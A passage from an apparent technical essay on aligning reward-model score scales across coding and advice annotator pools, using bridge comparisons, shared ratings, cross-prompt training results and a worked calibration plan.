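With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.2 points at best, and with 400 it is 0.1. Even 100 would easily reveal the 3-point offset in the running example. Lopsided comparisons provide less information. If one response is 3 points better, people choose it 95% of the time, and the laboratory needs about 5.5 times as many comparisons for the same precision. It should start with a small pilot to estimate the offset, then choose pairs that people are likely to find close in quality.

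The number of judges matters as well as the number of comparisons. Suppose judges vary in how much they favour code over advice, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If four judges make 100 comparisons each, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 0.25, and the total standard error is about 0.27. If 40 judges make ten comparisons each, the total falls to about 0.13 for the same number of labels.

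A single offset per domain corrects only the domain's average level. Some advice prompts may still score too high and others too low. Correcting these errors requires comparisons across many prompts, which the laboratory can add to the reward model's training data.

### Ratings on a shared rubric

Absolute ratings also link score levels across domains, and they don't require annotators to look at two unrelated prompts together. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 18,750 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with 25 ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts. Aligning two domains takes far fewer, because the laboratory needs only the average relationship between scores and ratings in each domain.

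Suppose one rating point corresponds to 2 score points, and single ratings scatter around the expected value with a standard deviation of 1 rating point. With 100 rated responses per domain, the standard error of the offset is about 0.28 score points. This is less precise than 100 good bridge comparisons and takes 200 labels. But ratings can cover the whole range of quality, so they also reveal a difference in scale.

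To put separate pools on one scale, either one panel should rate both domains or both pools should first rate some common examples. The rubric's criteria also have to mean the same thing in each domain. For example, raters can easily check whether a response "fully solves the user's problem" when the problem is a crashing function, but this is much harder when it is a dispute over rent.

Ratings contain errors too, and a laboratory that treats them as the truth will attribute some of the panel's errors to the reward model. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent sources of ratings. If the reward model's errors have a variance of 1, each panel's errors have a variance of 0.5, and all the errors are independent, then the difference between the scores and one panel's ratings has a variance of 1.5. The covariance between the differences for the two panels is 1, which is the variance of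 the reward model's errors alone. This method would not remove a bias that both panels share.

### Training on comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues tested whether comparing responses to different prompts gives better training data than comparing responses to the same prompt. They argue from theory that it should, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and average quality also has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry rule then picks the better response in about 73% of pairs from the same prompt and 78% of pairs from different prompts.

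Sun and colleagues had six language models answer prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models served as the annotators and labelled 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. The researchers trained new reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. Training on pairs from different prompts led to better picks.

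Comparing responses across prompts helped more when the two responses to each prompt were similar. When both came from the middle of a group of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped greatly. When the pair was the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt comparisons helped little but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs, the usual choice in practice, gave results similar to those for pairs from the middle.

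These results support comparing responses across prompts, but they do not yet show that doing so aligns annotator pools. The simulated annotators had a score for every response, so unfamiliar comparisons were no harder for them than familiar ones. The test also measured choices among responses to one prompt, which depend on the order of the scores and not on their levels. If the reward models that simulated the annotators were trained on same-prompt labels, part of the information about levels in their comparisons was arbitrary.

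Pairs with a clear difference get more correct labels, which can make them better for training, but close pairs are more useful for estimating the offset between two scales.

### Whether people can judge across unlike prompts

No published study seems to have measured how consistently people compare a code repair with a tactful reply. Even when comparing answers to the same prompt, people often choose differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between personalised answers three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. People would agree with themselves at this rate if each chose a usual favourite 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

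Inconsistency by itself increases the number of bridge comparisons needed but does not bias the result. If judges guess on half the pairs, the offset at which they split evenly does not change, but the laboratory needs four times as many comparisons to estimate it as precisely.

Bias is more serious, because collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't remove it. Exam researchers check whether judges favour work on the easier paper. Annotators might likewise prefer a flawless repair of a trivial bug to a thoughtful reply about a difficult family problem. They might also favour whichever subject they know better.

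Three checks can reveal problems with judges' comparisons across domains. Judges can repeat some comparisons a few days later. The laboratory can look for circular choices, such as preferring a repair to a reply, the reply to a summary, and the summary to the repair. Random choices would make a quarter of such triples circular. The laboratory can also ask half the judges "Which response better meets its user's request?" and the other half "Which response would its user value more?" If the two groups' answers give different offsets between domains, the laboratory has to choose which question to base its scores on.

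### A plan for the coding and advice pools

Suppose the reward model scores the clean repair 2, the clumsy repair 0, the tactful reply 5 and the blunt reply 4. The laboratory wants to use one threshold for both domains, so it needs score levels that are comparable across them. If it only wanted to reinforce responses by how far they score above the average for their own prompt, it could stop after the second step.

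1. **Choose the question and treat the labels alike.** The laboratory decides that the scores should measure how well a response meets its user's request. It trains on individual votes from both pools, because a majority vote in only one domain would change that domain's scale.
2. **Align the scales.** Both pools label 400 pairs that both can judge. The coding pool's choices imply gaps twice as large, so the laboratory doubles the advice scores. The tactful reply now scores 10 and the blunt reply 8.
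3. **Align the levels.** People who can judge both kinds of response make 100 pilot comparisons between repairs and replies. Then 40 of them make ten comparisons each on pairs chosen to be close. They split evenly when the doubled advice score is 8 points higher than the coding score, so the laboratory subtracts 8.
4. **Test the result on new prompts.** The judges compare 100 pairs of good responses and 100 pairs of poor ones, where the adjusted scores predict an even split. Each observed share has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If repairs win 65% of the comparisons between good responses and 35% of those between poor ones, the scales still differ. If they win 65% of both, the offset is wrong.

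The complete adjustment for advice is $r' = 2r - 8$, which gives the tactful reply a score of 2 and the blunt reply 0, the same scores as the two repairs. The multiplier has to come first, because changing it later would also change the offset.

The plan requires 1,500 labels: 800 from the two pools, 500 to find the offset and 200 for the test. That is a small addition to a dataset as large as *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Finding people who can judge both code and advice may cost more than the labels.

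The laboratory can apply the formula according to the domain of the prompt, or add the new comparisons to the training data and let the reward model learn the adjustment. With either method, the reward model may still overrate general tips given in answer to a coding prompt. To prevent this, annotators in the coding pool should also compare such tips with real repairs of the same function. These comparisons require only ordinary same-prompt labels.

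The laboratory will need to recheck the adjustment when a vendor changes its instructions or the policy starts writing very different responses. If the judges' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, the laboratory should keep a separate threshold for each domain.
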